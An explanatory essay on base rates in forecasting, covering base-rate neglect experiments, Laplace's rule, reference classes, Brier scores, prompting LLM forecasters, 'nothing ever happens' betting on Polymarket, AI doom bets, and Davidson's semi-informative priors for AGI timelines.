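# Base rates in forecasting and the dispute over using them for AI

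## What a base rate is and how to forecast from one

A base rate is the share of a chosen set of past cases in which an event occurred. If 20 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 20%. Forecasters learn to look for this number before they study the details of a question, and to move away from it only for a good reason. The advice grew out of psychology experiments in the early 1970s. It has since spread to project planning, forecasting tournaments and, lately, the instructions that engineers write for AI forecasting systems.

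The advice is easiest to follow when there are many similar past cases. Two much-discussed forecasts about AI lack such cases. Nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can, and no AI has caused human extinction or a lasting collapse or loss of control. Forecasters disagree about which past events are similar enough to use, and some doubt that any are.

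### Terms that forecasters swap

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates a base rate. A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering the evidence about the particular case. An outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases, while an inside view is based on the details and causes of the case at hand.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted the inside and outside views in 1993, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A manager who takes the inside view starts from the plan and imagines how it will unfold, and the forecast comes out too optimistic. Project planners later turned the outside view into a routine called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts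 that the American Planning Association recommended it in 2005 as an addition to traditional methods.

In practice people use several of these terms interchangeably, but Ryan Beck distinguishes them in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting website Metaculus. The early psychological work used "base rate" for a fact about a population. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. Forecasters now also use the term for how often something has happened over time, which is a weaker basis for a probability. Suppose, to take Beck's made-up figure, that North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last 50 years. Five per cent is a sensible starting point for next year, but a government decides whether to test for political reasons, not by random draw.

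A prior is broader than a base rate, since it can rest on a theory or a hunch as well as on a count. The meaning of "outside view" has widened the most. Beck cites the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who objects that people apply the phrase to trend extrapolation and even to their own intuition about how common something is. Kahneman and Lovallo had classed extrapolating current trends as part of the inside view.

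### The engineers and the lawyers

The evidence that people neglect base rates predates discussion of inside and outside views by twenty years. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, a 1972 research bulletin that became a journal article in 1973, Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people predict by resemblance. They pick the outcome that best matches their impression of the case and pay little attention to how common that outcome is.

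In one experiment, a group of participants estimated how many graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group read a sketch of an imaginary student and ranked the fields by how similar the student seemed to the students in each. A third group read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely the student was to be in them. The likelihood rankings followed the similarity rankings more closely than they followed the estimated sizes of the fields.

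In the better-known experiment, participants read short personality descriptions supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. The experimenters varied the base rate by telling some participants that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and telling others the reverse. All participants then judged the probability that each description belonged to an engineer. They also judged the probability that a person picked at random from the pool, with no description, would be an engineer.

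Participants answered correctly when they had no description, so they had understood the numbers. When they had a description, they ignored the numbers. Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that the two groups gave "essentially the same probability judgments". Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people judge a case by its details and give the base rate too little weight.

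How far apart should the two groups have been? Suppose a description is four times likelier to fit an engineer than a lawyer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With 30 engineers among the 100 people, the prior odds are 30 to 70. The description multiplies these odds by four, giving 120 to 70, or a probability of 63%. With 70 engineers, the odds become 280 to 30, or 90%. The description is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the right answers differ by 27 percentage points.

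The factor of four is only an illustration. Both groups read the same descriptions, so the likelihood ratio cancels out when the groups are compared. For every description, however informative, the odds in the engineer-heavy condition should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the odds in the other. Kahneman and Tversky could therefore detect the error without deciding how much any description should have changed people's estimates. The argument holds only if participants believed what the experimenters told them about the pool, a condition that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) states in its own version of the derivation. Someone who doubted that the descriptions were a random sample could ignore the 70 and the 30 without breaking Bayes' rule.

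Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people who neglect base rates when a problem uses percentages do better when it uses natural frequencies, meaning plain counts of cases. This may be because the counts already include the base rate, so readers don't have to remember to apply it separately. In the engineers problem, suppose the description fits 40% of engineers and 10% of lawyers. In a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 12 engineers and 7 lawyers, so the chance that the person described is an engineer is 12 out of 19, or 63%.

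Language models are trained on human writing, so they might have picked up the same neglect of base rates. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 the Kahneman and Tversky problem 100 times each. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time, and Claude 3 Opus never did. The problem is famous, so some of the models may have memorized the answer.

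In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) avoided this difficulty by writing new scenarios and testing current models on them. Each scenario described a test with known error rates and came in versions with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. When the base rate is 1%, and the test catches 90% of true cases but also flags 10% of the rest, a case that tests positive has only an 8.3% probability of being a true one. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave answers very close to the correct figures, whether the scenario used percentages or counts.

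The exceptions in Jhang's study were models that answered without first reasoning step by step. When the numbers were part of a short story, four such models missed the correct answer by between 11 and 26 percentage points on average, across several answer scales. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, missed by less than a tenth of a point. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports the same difference between the two kinds of model on other tasks. Textbook base-rate neglect seems nearly gone from current reasoning models, at least when they are given the base rate.

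### From a reference class to a forecast

Outside the laboratory, forecasters have to find the base rate themselves. They choose a reference class, count how often the event happened in it, correct for a small sample, compare the answer with those from other classes, and only then adjust for the specific case. A good example from Beck's essay is estimating, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the chance that US inflation would exceed 5% in a given year.

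Start with the most recent 30 years, on the grounds that they resemble the present more than the 1950s do. Inflation passed 5% in none of them. Taken literally, the count gives a probability of zero, and no sensible forecaster would accept any odds on that basis. Beck remarks that a base rate of 0% is rarely sensible and points to the standard repair, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s occurrences in n trials, the chance of an occurrence on the next trial is

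(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 0 in 30 years this gives 1/32, or about 3%.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, independently of the others, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the first trial. After s occurrences in n trials, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), and the average of p under those weights is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record, so with no trials the rule gives 1/2. The addition has a large effect on short records that fades as they lengthen. Three trials without an occurrence give 20%, and a thousand give about 0.1%.

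The choice of time unit can also change the answer. If an event has not happened in two years of observation, Laplace's rule applied to years gives it a 1/4 chance of happening in the coming year. Counting in months gives 24 trials without an occurrence, and the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is 12/37, or 32%. After 30 years without an occurrence, the two results are nearly the same (3.1% counting in years and 3.2% in months). Beck notes that people have devised versions of the rule to deal with this discrepancy.

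Looking further back gives a much higher base rate. Inflation exceeded 5% in 15 of the last 73 years, so Laplace's rule gives 16/75, or about 21%. That is seven times the forecast from the shorter period, even though both use the same statistic for the same country.

Neither class is the correct one. As the logician John Venn wrote in 1876, "each individual thing has not one distinct and appropriate class or group". Any event has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and we file it under one of them only out of habit. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Someone forecasting a civil war in the United States could count all civil wars, or only those in countries with certain traits, and each choice produces a different base rate even when the data are perfectly accurate.

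Venn also described the trade-off in choosing a class. A narrower class is better because its members are more like the case at hand, but a class that is too narrow leaves too few cases to count. No formula determines how narrow the class should be, so critics can accuse people of picking the class that suits them.

The choice between the 30-year and 73-year inflation classes depends on more than sample size. All 15 high-inflation years fall in the first 43 years of the long record. If every year had carried the same 20% chance of high inflation, the probability of 30 years in a row without it would have been about one in a thousand, so something about the economy or its management must have changed. A forecaster who chooses the 30-year class is betting that the change will last, while the 73-year class allows that the older conditions might return. A forecaster who cannot decide may combine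 the two, as Beck suggests, and a plain average gives about 12%.

The forecaster considers the details of the case only after finding the base rate. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gave the example of guessing a woman's height while knowing only the city where she lives. The best guess is the average height of women there. If the forecaster then learns that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, the guess moves up from that average. Kahneman claimed only that the outside view, which supplies the starting point, indicates "where the ballpark is" if the reference class is well chosen.

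A forecaster can adjust a probability using Bayes' rule. Suppose she starts from 12% and judges that current news, such as a global shutdown followed by very large government spending, is three times as likely before a year of high inflation as before an ordinary one. The odds triple, and the forecast rises to about 29%. The factor of three is the weak point because it isn't based on a count of past cases. At this stage many forecasters also lean towards the status quo outcome, the one that holds if nothing relevant changes before the deadline.

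Inflation surged. Beck admits to sticking too closely to base rates and failing to foresee how much inflation would rise or for how long, and suspects that the Federal Reserve and other economic institutions may have made the same mistake. Beck thinks the past years in the sample were little guide to a pandemic year because most of them contained nothing like a global pandemic.

Beck therefore decides whether to abandon the base rate by asking if the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. This test is hard to apply because some conditions change while others stay the same, so Beck's rule of thumb is "If in doubt, don't throw the base rate out." Another reason to keep the base rate is that it reflects causes the forecaster has not thought of, which an analysis of the particular case leaves out.

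Another difficulty with the test is that a great deal had changed in 2020, and inflation was only one of many things that might have departed from their past patterns. The surge also counts more against the reference class that gave 3% than against the one that gave 21%, because events with a 21% chance happen about one time in five.

### Evidence that the method helps

One outcome cannot settle whether a method works. Forecasters judge methods over many questions, usually with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

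Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave the event in question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the inflation question, the forecast of 3% scores 0.94, the forecast of 21% scores 0.62, and the adjusted forecast of 29% scores 0.50.

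The base rate is itself a useful benchmark. If 20% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time scores 0.16, much better than the coin-flipper, without knowing anything about any single event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares AI forecasts with the base rate for each group of questions. It also uses a decomposition from 1973 that splits the score into three parts. Reliability measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The third part depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide. Someone who always states the base rate has perfect reliability but no resolution, and needs knowledge of the particular cases to do better.

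The study usually cited on human forecasters is a 2016 paper by Chang and co-authors about training and practice in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Beck links to it as evidence that using base rates goes along with better accuracy. This is a correlation, and people who look up a base rate are probably careful in other ways too, so it is unclear how much of their better accuracy comes from the base rate.

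Experiments on language models can isolate the effect of an instruction to start from the base rate. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) already prompt the model to begin with the outside view and anchor its initial estimate there, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate the forecast. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this kind of instruction. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared 37 prompts with a bare request for a probability. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

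One of the prompts, "Base Rate First", asked for the historical frequency of similar events and told the model to adjust from there. It improved the Brier score by 0.011, against typical scores of about 0.21. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. A simpler analysis gave a statistically significant gain of 0.016, but it treated answers to the same question as independent. In a follow-up that added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, the researchers combined the base-rate prompt with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the improvement disappeared.

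A prompt that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning clearly worsened the Brier score, by 0.030. It led the models to make bolder forecasts, on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the bare request, and the Brier score penalizes bold errors heavily.

The small gain is weak evidence against using base rates, because the models may have been using them without the reminder. Base rates also could not help much with some of the questions, such as whether the average temperature at a French airport would be higher in a week, where the historical frequency must be close to one half.

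## Betting that nothing will happen

Forecasters who lean towards the status quo outcome have a slogan, "nothing ever happens". Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* traces it to the politics board of the internet forum 4chan, where users were writing it by July 2014, often to complain that some predicted upheaval had not arrived. Traders later took it up. According to Blockworks' *Why investors should say ‘no’ more often*, a newsletter column from May 2025, they mean that life and markets stay surprisingly steady despite constant dramatic headlines, so it pays to bet that the events predicted in those headlines won't happen. The column cites a trader who made about $2.1 million betting No on nearly everything at Polymarket, a website where people trade on future events. One big winner is weak evidence that the strategy works, because people who tried it and lost are less likely to be written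 about.

The rule behind the slogan is still reasonable. A ceasefire by the end of June requires two governments to agree in time, and if they do nothing, there won't be one. Many questions about change work this way, so a forecaster who knows nothing else should lean towards no change. How far to lean depends on the base rate, which is how often such questions have ended in change. The reference class for that rate is the set of questions people chose to ask.

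### The status quo on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is in its standard prompt, which Benjamin Wilson, an engineer there, published in 2025 while testing alternatives to it. Before giving a probability, the language model must also write down how much time is left, the status quo outcome, a scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes.

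Wilson's test provides little evidence about whether that reminder helps. It scored the bots on 230 questions as if the Metaculus community's probabilities were correct, so a bot that copied the community's forecasts, mistakes included, would get the maximum score of 38.8. Answering 50% to every question earned 0. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the standard prompt scored 20.3, slightly ahead of two prompts that an automated search had produced. With the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it scored −6.4, behind both of them. The prompts differed in many ways at once, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the sentence about the status quo.

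The share of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions that resolve No is one indication of how often the status quo holds. Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders, made a rough count in July 2020. Historically, about 30% of these questions had resolved Yes. Since 1 March of that year the share had been 54%, and 62% among the site's pandemic questions.

A forecaster who answered every question with the old rate of 30% would have had a Brier score of 0.21 in ordinary times. Over those months, the same forecaster would have scored about 0.31 on the main site, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Things were certainly happening, which was Aguirre's explanation, but people were probably also writing different questions. Someone who asks in March whether cases will pass a threshold by May can set it at ten thousand or ten million, and the share of Yes answers depends on that choice.

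Question writers also decide which outcome counts as Yes. If nothing changes and the ceasefire holds, the answer to "Will the ceasefire hold?" is Yes, but the answer to "Will the ceasefire collapse?" is No. The share of questions that end in No is therefore only a rough guide to how often nothing changes.

### A bot that only buys No

On 12 April 2026 the artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin published the code of a trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens, which buys No on Polymarket's non-sports markets. According to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, the idea came from Polymarket's own figure that 73.3% of all its resolved markets had ended in No. By August, Polymarket put the share at 73.8%. Crispin told followers not to expect profits.

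A Polymarket share pays $1 if its side wins and nothing if it loses, so the bot's profit depends on what it pays. If No wins 73.3% of the time, a No share bought at price c earns on average

0.733 × $1 − c

A buyer who pays 75 cents for No loses 1.7 cents a share on average, while one who pays 65 cents gains 8.3 cents, a return of nearly 13%. Crispin acknowledged that the bot has to buy below 73 cents to profit in the long run. He set its ceiling at 65 cents and had it look for new markets where No costs close to 50.

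The 8.3 cents may not exist, because the 73.3% describes all markets and the bot buys only where No is cheap. If 100 markets had perfectly accurate prices, No might cost 95 cents in 60 of them and win 95% of the time, and cost 40 cents in the other 40 and win 40% of the time. No would then win 73 of the 100, almost exactly Polymarket's figure. But the price ceiling would limit the bot to the 40 cheaper markets, where it would break even before fees. No is often cheap because traders know of some reason to expect a Yes. Crispin needs to know how often No wins in markets where it costs 65 cents or less, which the site-wide share does not measure.

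Part of that share also comes from how Polymarket divides up its questions. If an election has ten candidates and each gets a market, nine of the markets will end in No whoever wins. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that the average Polymarket event contains 2.4 markets, and the average weather event nearly eight. If eight markets cover the possible temperatures in a city and only one can be right, seven will end in No even if the day is the hottest ever recorded.

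Shorter deadlines also lower the price of a Yes share. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compares 56 markets about Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. A Yes share cost 10 cents on average when the market named a single day, 25 cents when it allowed up to a week, and 43 cents when it allowed longer.

Someone betting on No could still profit if other traders systematically overpaid for unlikely outcomes. Economists have found this pattern, called the favourite–longshot bias, in betting markets for decades. In one horse-racing study that Blockworks cites, bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets placed at random.

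The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million trades to compare the price of each share with its eventual payoff. Shares bought below 10 cents (longshots) lost 19 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes zero. Shares bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.8 cents per dollar, before fees. Longshots lost 6.3% when each market counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers pooled the markets within each event and counted each event equally, because the losses were concentrated in events with many markets. In sports, longshots made money.

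So the best-supported profit from backing the likely side is less than a cent per dollar, and it appears at prices of 90 cents and above. Crispin's bot pays at most 65 cents, so it never buys at those prices.

Betting on No is especially risky for questions about war. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 66,425 large bets on unlikely outcomes, each worth at least $2,500 within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of them won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. If the prices had been accurate, no more than about 35% should have won. Someone who took the other side of every military and defence bet, with the same number of shares each time, would have paid at least 65 cents a share, won 48% of the time and lost at least 17 cents a share on average.

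The collective suspects that insiders placed some of these bets, since officials and soldiers can know about a strike before the public does. In the last twelve hours before military markets closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones. The collective also grants that longshots can win too often without any insiders, as they did when traders underestimated Donald Trump's chances in 2024. It counted bets rather than events, so a single surprise attack that drew hundreds of bets can raise the win rate sharply, which makes 52% a poor estimate of how often unlikely military events occur. But a trader who used the pooled 14% as the base rate for longshots on military action would have greatly underestimated how often those bets won.

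### Bundles of nothing

Polymarket also sells the slogan itself as a bet. Each of its "Nothing Ever Happens" markets lists several events and resolves Yes only if none of them occurs by the deadline. (A bot that bought No here would be betting that something happens.)

The more events a bet covers, the less likely it is that none of them will occur. If the events are independent, the chance that none occurs is the product of each one's chance of not occurring. With ten events at 5% each, the chance of nothing is 60%. Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) covers the whole year and lists 13 conditions, among them a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, an earthquake of magnitude 9 and Jeffrey Epstein turning out to be alive. In its report on Crispin's bot, Protos gave the price of "nothing" as 56%, or an average chance of 4.4% per condition. By late August, with a third of the year left, the price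 had risen to 82%, or 1.5% per condition.

Real events are often linked. Polymarket's rules for February 2026 listed ten conditions, including a US strike on Iran, an Israeli strike on Iran and the removal of Iran's supreme leader, and one war could bring about all three. Because linked events like these tend to happen together, the chance that none of them happens is higher than the product of their separate chances of not happening.

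Orrery's *Nothing Ever Happens*, an archived record, lists the July 2025 bundle as a win for "nothing". In six other bundles from that year, the last trades listed by the data site Struct priced one side at 99.8 or 99.9 cents, which leaves little doubt about the winner. Accrue's *Nothing Ever Happens* gives the rules of a later bundle, the US Strike Edition, which covered possible US strikes on five countries.

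| Deadline | Conditions | Winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | 5 | Nothing | Struct |
| 31 July 2025 | 5 | Nothing | Orrery |
| 31 August 2025 | 4 | Something | Struct |
| 30 September 2025 | 6 | Nothing | Struct |
| 31 October 2025 | 6 | Something | Struct |
| 30 November 2025 | 6 | Nothing | Struct |
| 31 December 2025 | 5 | Nothing | Struct |
| 31 March 2026 (US Strike Edition) | 5 | Something | Protos |

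"Nothing" won five of these seven bundles from 2025, which are only part of the series, but it did badly in early 2026. The US attack on Iran in February met one of that month's ten conditions, and US military action also decided the US Strike Edition.

The lists don't always use "nothing" in its ordinary sense. In the November bundle, a continued US government shutdown counted as something happening, so "nothing" could win only if the shutdown ended. Deadlines also affect the result. The December bundle included a US military engagement with Venezuela, but the engagement came after the deadline and "nothing" won. By the time Polymarket wrote the US Strike Edition, the condition was "another" US strike on Venezuela.

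### Paying the pessimist first

Over longer periods, interest distorts the odds implied by market prices. Traders put about $3.3 million into a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports the return for those who bet No, which means buying a contract that pays $1 for about 95 cents. Traders who were certain of No probably still wanted a return for tying up their money for a year, so the implied 5% chance of the Second Coming likely overstates what they believed.

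Bets on an AI catastrophe have this problem and a worse one, which is that the winner cannot collect if the world ends. The pessimist therefore has to be paid first and pay back a larger sum if the world survives. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI may kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030.

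Let p be the probability that AI ends the world in time. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and expects to pay (1 − p) × $200. Ignoring interest, the two amounts are equal when p is 50%, so the bet appears to set someone above even odds against someone below them. But the money has 13 years to grow. If Yudkowsky discounts future payments by 2% a year after inflation, the break-even point solves

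100 = (1 − p) × 200 / 1.02^13

and p falls to about 35%.

Even that figure may be a poor guide to what Yudkowsky believes. Suppose a bank would lend $100 at 2% above inflation. The debt in 2030 would be about $129 if the world survived, and nobody would collect it if the world ended. A borrower who can get that loan is better off with it than with the bet, whatever p is. Caplan likewise gives up nothing by betting if the world is ruined, because his savings would be worthless however he had invested them. If the world survives and Yudkowsky pays, Caplan earns about 5.5% a year after inflation. The bet puts both men's views on the public record, but financially it is a loan, so its terms are a poor measure of either man's probability of doom.

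Bets on when AGI will arrive avoid part of this difficulty, because both sides can expect to be alive to settle. In an online debate over whether AGI would come by 2030, one sceptic offered bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines "or what they supposedly imply", and suggested betting on global catastrophes, unemployment, economic growth or energy consumption. These outcomes are easier to measure than whether a system counts as AGI, but a person can expect AGI in 2028 and still doubt that it will affect the unemployment figures by 2030. Someone who thinks money will matter much less after AGI also has a reason to decline even a fair bet. Refusing to bet is therefore weak evidence that believers in short timelines are insincere.

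### Nothing until superintelligence

One version of the slogan is that nothing ever happens until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. On this view, people who follow AI closely overestimate how likely any particular event is before then, and how much it will matter. Its proponents argue that capable coding agents are cheap and available to any business, yet have had surprisingly little effect on the economy and daily life. This view is pessimistic because some safety plans rely on a period in which weaker AI systems visibly change the world and help researchers with the hardest safety work. If life looks normal until superintelligence arrives, that period may never come.

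The claim about overestimation can be checked against forecasts. In an early batch of 16 resolved numerical Metaculus questions relevant to the speed or safety of AI, 8 came out faster or less safe than forecast and 8 slower or safer. If forecasters habitually expected too much, the results would not have split so evenly. The forecasters were overconfident, though. Only 2 of the 16 answers fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where about 8 should have.

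A better-known case goes against the slogan. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Defenders of the slogan can answer that a medal shows what AI is capable of, while their claim is mainly about its effects on the wider world.

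Those effects look small by their current level but large by their growth rate. One critic replied that AI companies' revenue had reached about 0.4% of US GDP and was tripling every year. Three more years at that pace would take it to about 11%. Some defenders therefore restate the slogan as "nothing ever happens relative to baseline trends". This version is much easier to defend but much less reassuring, because a steady trend like this leads to an enormous change.

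The expiry date itself is harder to test. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never come and someone who thinks it will come without warning both expect to see no signs of it, so a lack of signs doesn't favour either view. Each year without superintelligence does favour the first view, but this evidence builds slowly. If the second person gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in a given year and it doesn't arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second view against the first by 0.9.

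## Base rates for the arrival of AGI

Each year without AGI is weak evidence that it is hard to build, and that evidence accumulates. The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and in the 70 years since, its researchers have not achieved AGI, one of their central aims. The success rate is 0 in 70, which is no more usable than the 0 in 30 for high inflation. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/72 that AGI will arrive in the coming year.

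Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, reworked that calculation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than paying the human. To set a prior, he asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if all they had known since 1956 was how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived.

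### Seventy failed years

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that its initial estimate is too high. Anyone applying it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The failures since then have lowered the estimate a lot, but Davidson thinks it is still too high because it started so high.

His remedy is to choose the starting point, which he calls the first-trial probability. Where Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, Davidson adds one success and more failures, 299 of them for a first-trial probability of 1/300. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n real failures the chance of success on the next trial is

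1 / (N + n)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

because the chances of failing each time multiply together and nearly all the terms cancel.

If each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures. Laplace's rule, which assumes a first-trial probability of 1/2, then gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 10/379, or about 2.6%.

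| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, seventy years without AGI lower the ten-year forecast by only about half a percentage point. Changing the first-trial probability to 1/100 more than doubles the forecast. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after seven decades, so the forecast depends mostly on the starting assumption and very little on the historical record.

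Davidson arrived at 1/300 by asking what kinds of thing AGI is and how long such things usually take. He thought the most relevant class was technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, his conservative estimate was a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic estimate was 50% within 50 years, or about 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures supplied the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance that an open one would be resolved in the next year of research, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

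A forecaster must also decide how much the starting probability should change as years pass without success. This depends on how many imaginary successes the forecaster assumes, with enough imaginary failures to keep the starting probability the same. If that probability is 1/100 a year and 50 years pass without success, it falls to 1/105 with ten imaginary successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson preferred to assume between a half and one imaginary success. He thought the drop to 1/600 was much too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising if the yearly chance is 1/100.

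### Years, researchers and computing power

The starting date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% counting from 1956 and 4.8% counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Counting from 5000 BC, because people have arguably been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the estimate to 0.22% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 21st century. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the 5000 BC start gave 2.7%.

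The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson tried defining trials by growth in the total number of years researchers had spent on AI, and by growth in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. If each 1% increase in total research effort is a trial, a year in which the total grows by 10% contains about ten trials. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contained an unusually large number of trials. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting computing power.

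He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. Laplace's rule without modifications, at the time of his report, gave 20% by 2036.

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 summary of the method, objected that the idea of a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense and called the approach useless. Nobody attempts AGI once a year and either succeeds or fails. Davidson had conceded that the trials are unrealistic but argued that they are only a way of spreading probability over how much effort AGI will take. As a check, he built models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades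 their yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from his original model.

A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low.

### Growth, failed predictions and breakthroughs

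Other forecasters start from economic growth. Output per person in rich countries has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century, including while electrification, computers and the internet spread. If AGI would multiply that rate, as many AGI forecasters expect, its arrival would have no precedent in this long record, so a forecaster using this base rate should give it a low probability.

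Growth was far slower for most of history and then sped up, so a longer record gives less reason to treat steady 2% growth as a law. Davidson used similar reasoning to set an upper limit on the probability of AGI. He assumed that two past developments, usually taken to be farming and industry, had transformed work and society as much as AGI is expected to, and that the chance of another was proportional to technological progress. The resulting limit on the first-trial probability was 1/130, which still allows about a 5% chance of AGI over the next ten years.

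Past economic growth is also a better guide to AI's economic effects than to its abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Many of them had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

A second reference class consists of failed predictions about AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

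A collection of failed forecasts can't supply a base rate, because it leaves out the forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does count successes, and by September 2026 one of its five settled forecasts had come true. But five is a very small sample, and the site picks the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked experts' dates for a list of AI milestones and found that six were too early and six too late.

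Predictions of AGI have a further problem as a reference class. Every prediction that has come due was wrong, but this would be true whether AGI were one year away or a thousand, because people stop forecasting its arrival once it has arrived. The failures show that some eminent researchers were overconfident, which is a reason to discount confident forecasts today. Beyond that, they add only the information that AGI has not arrived, which the 70-year count already includes.

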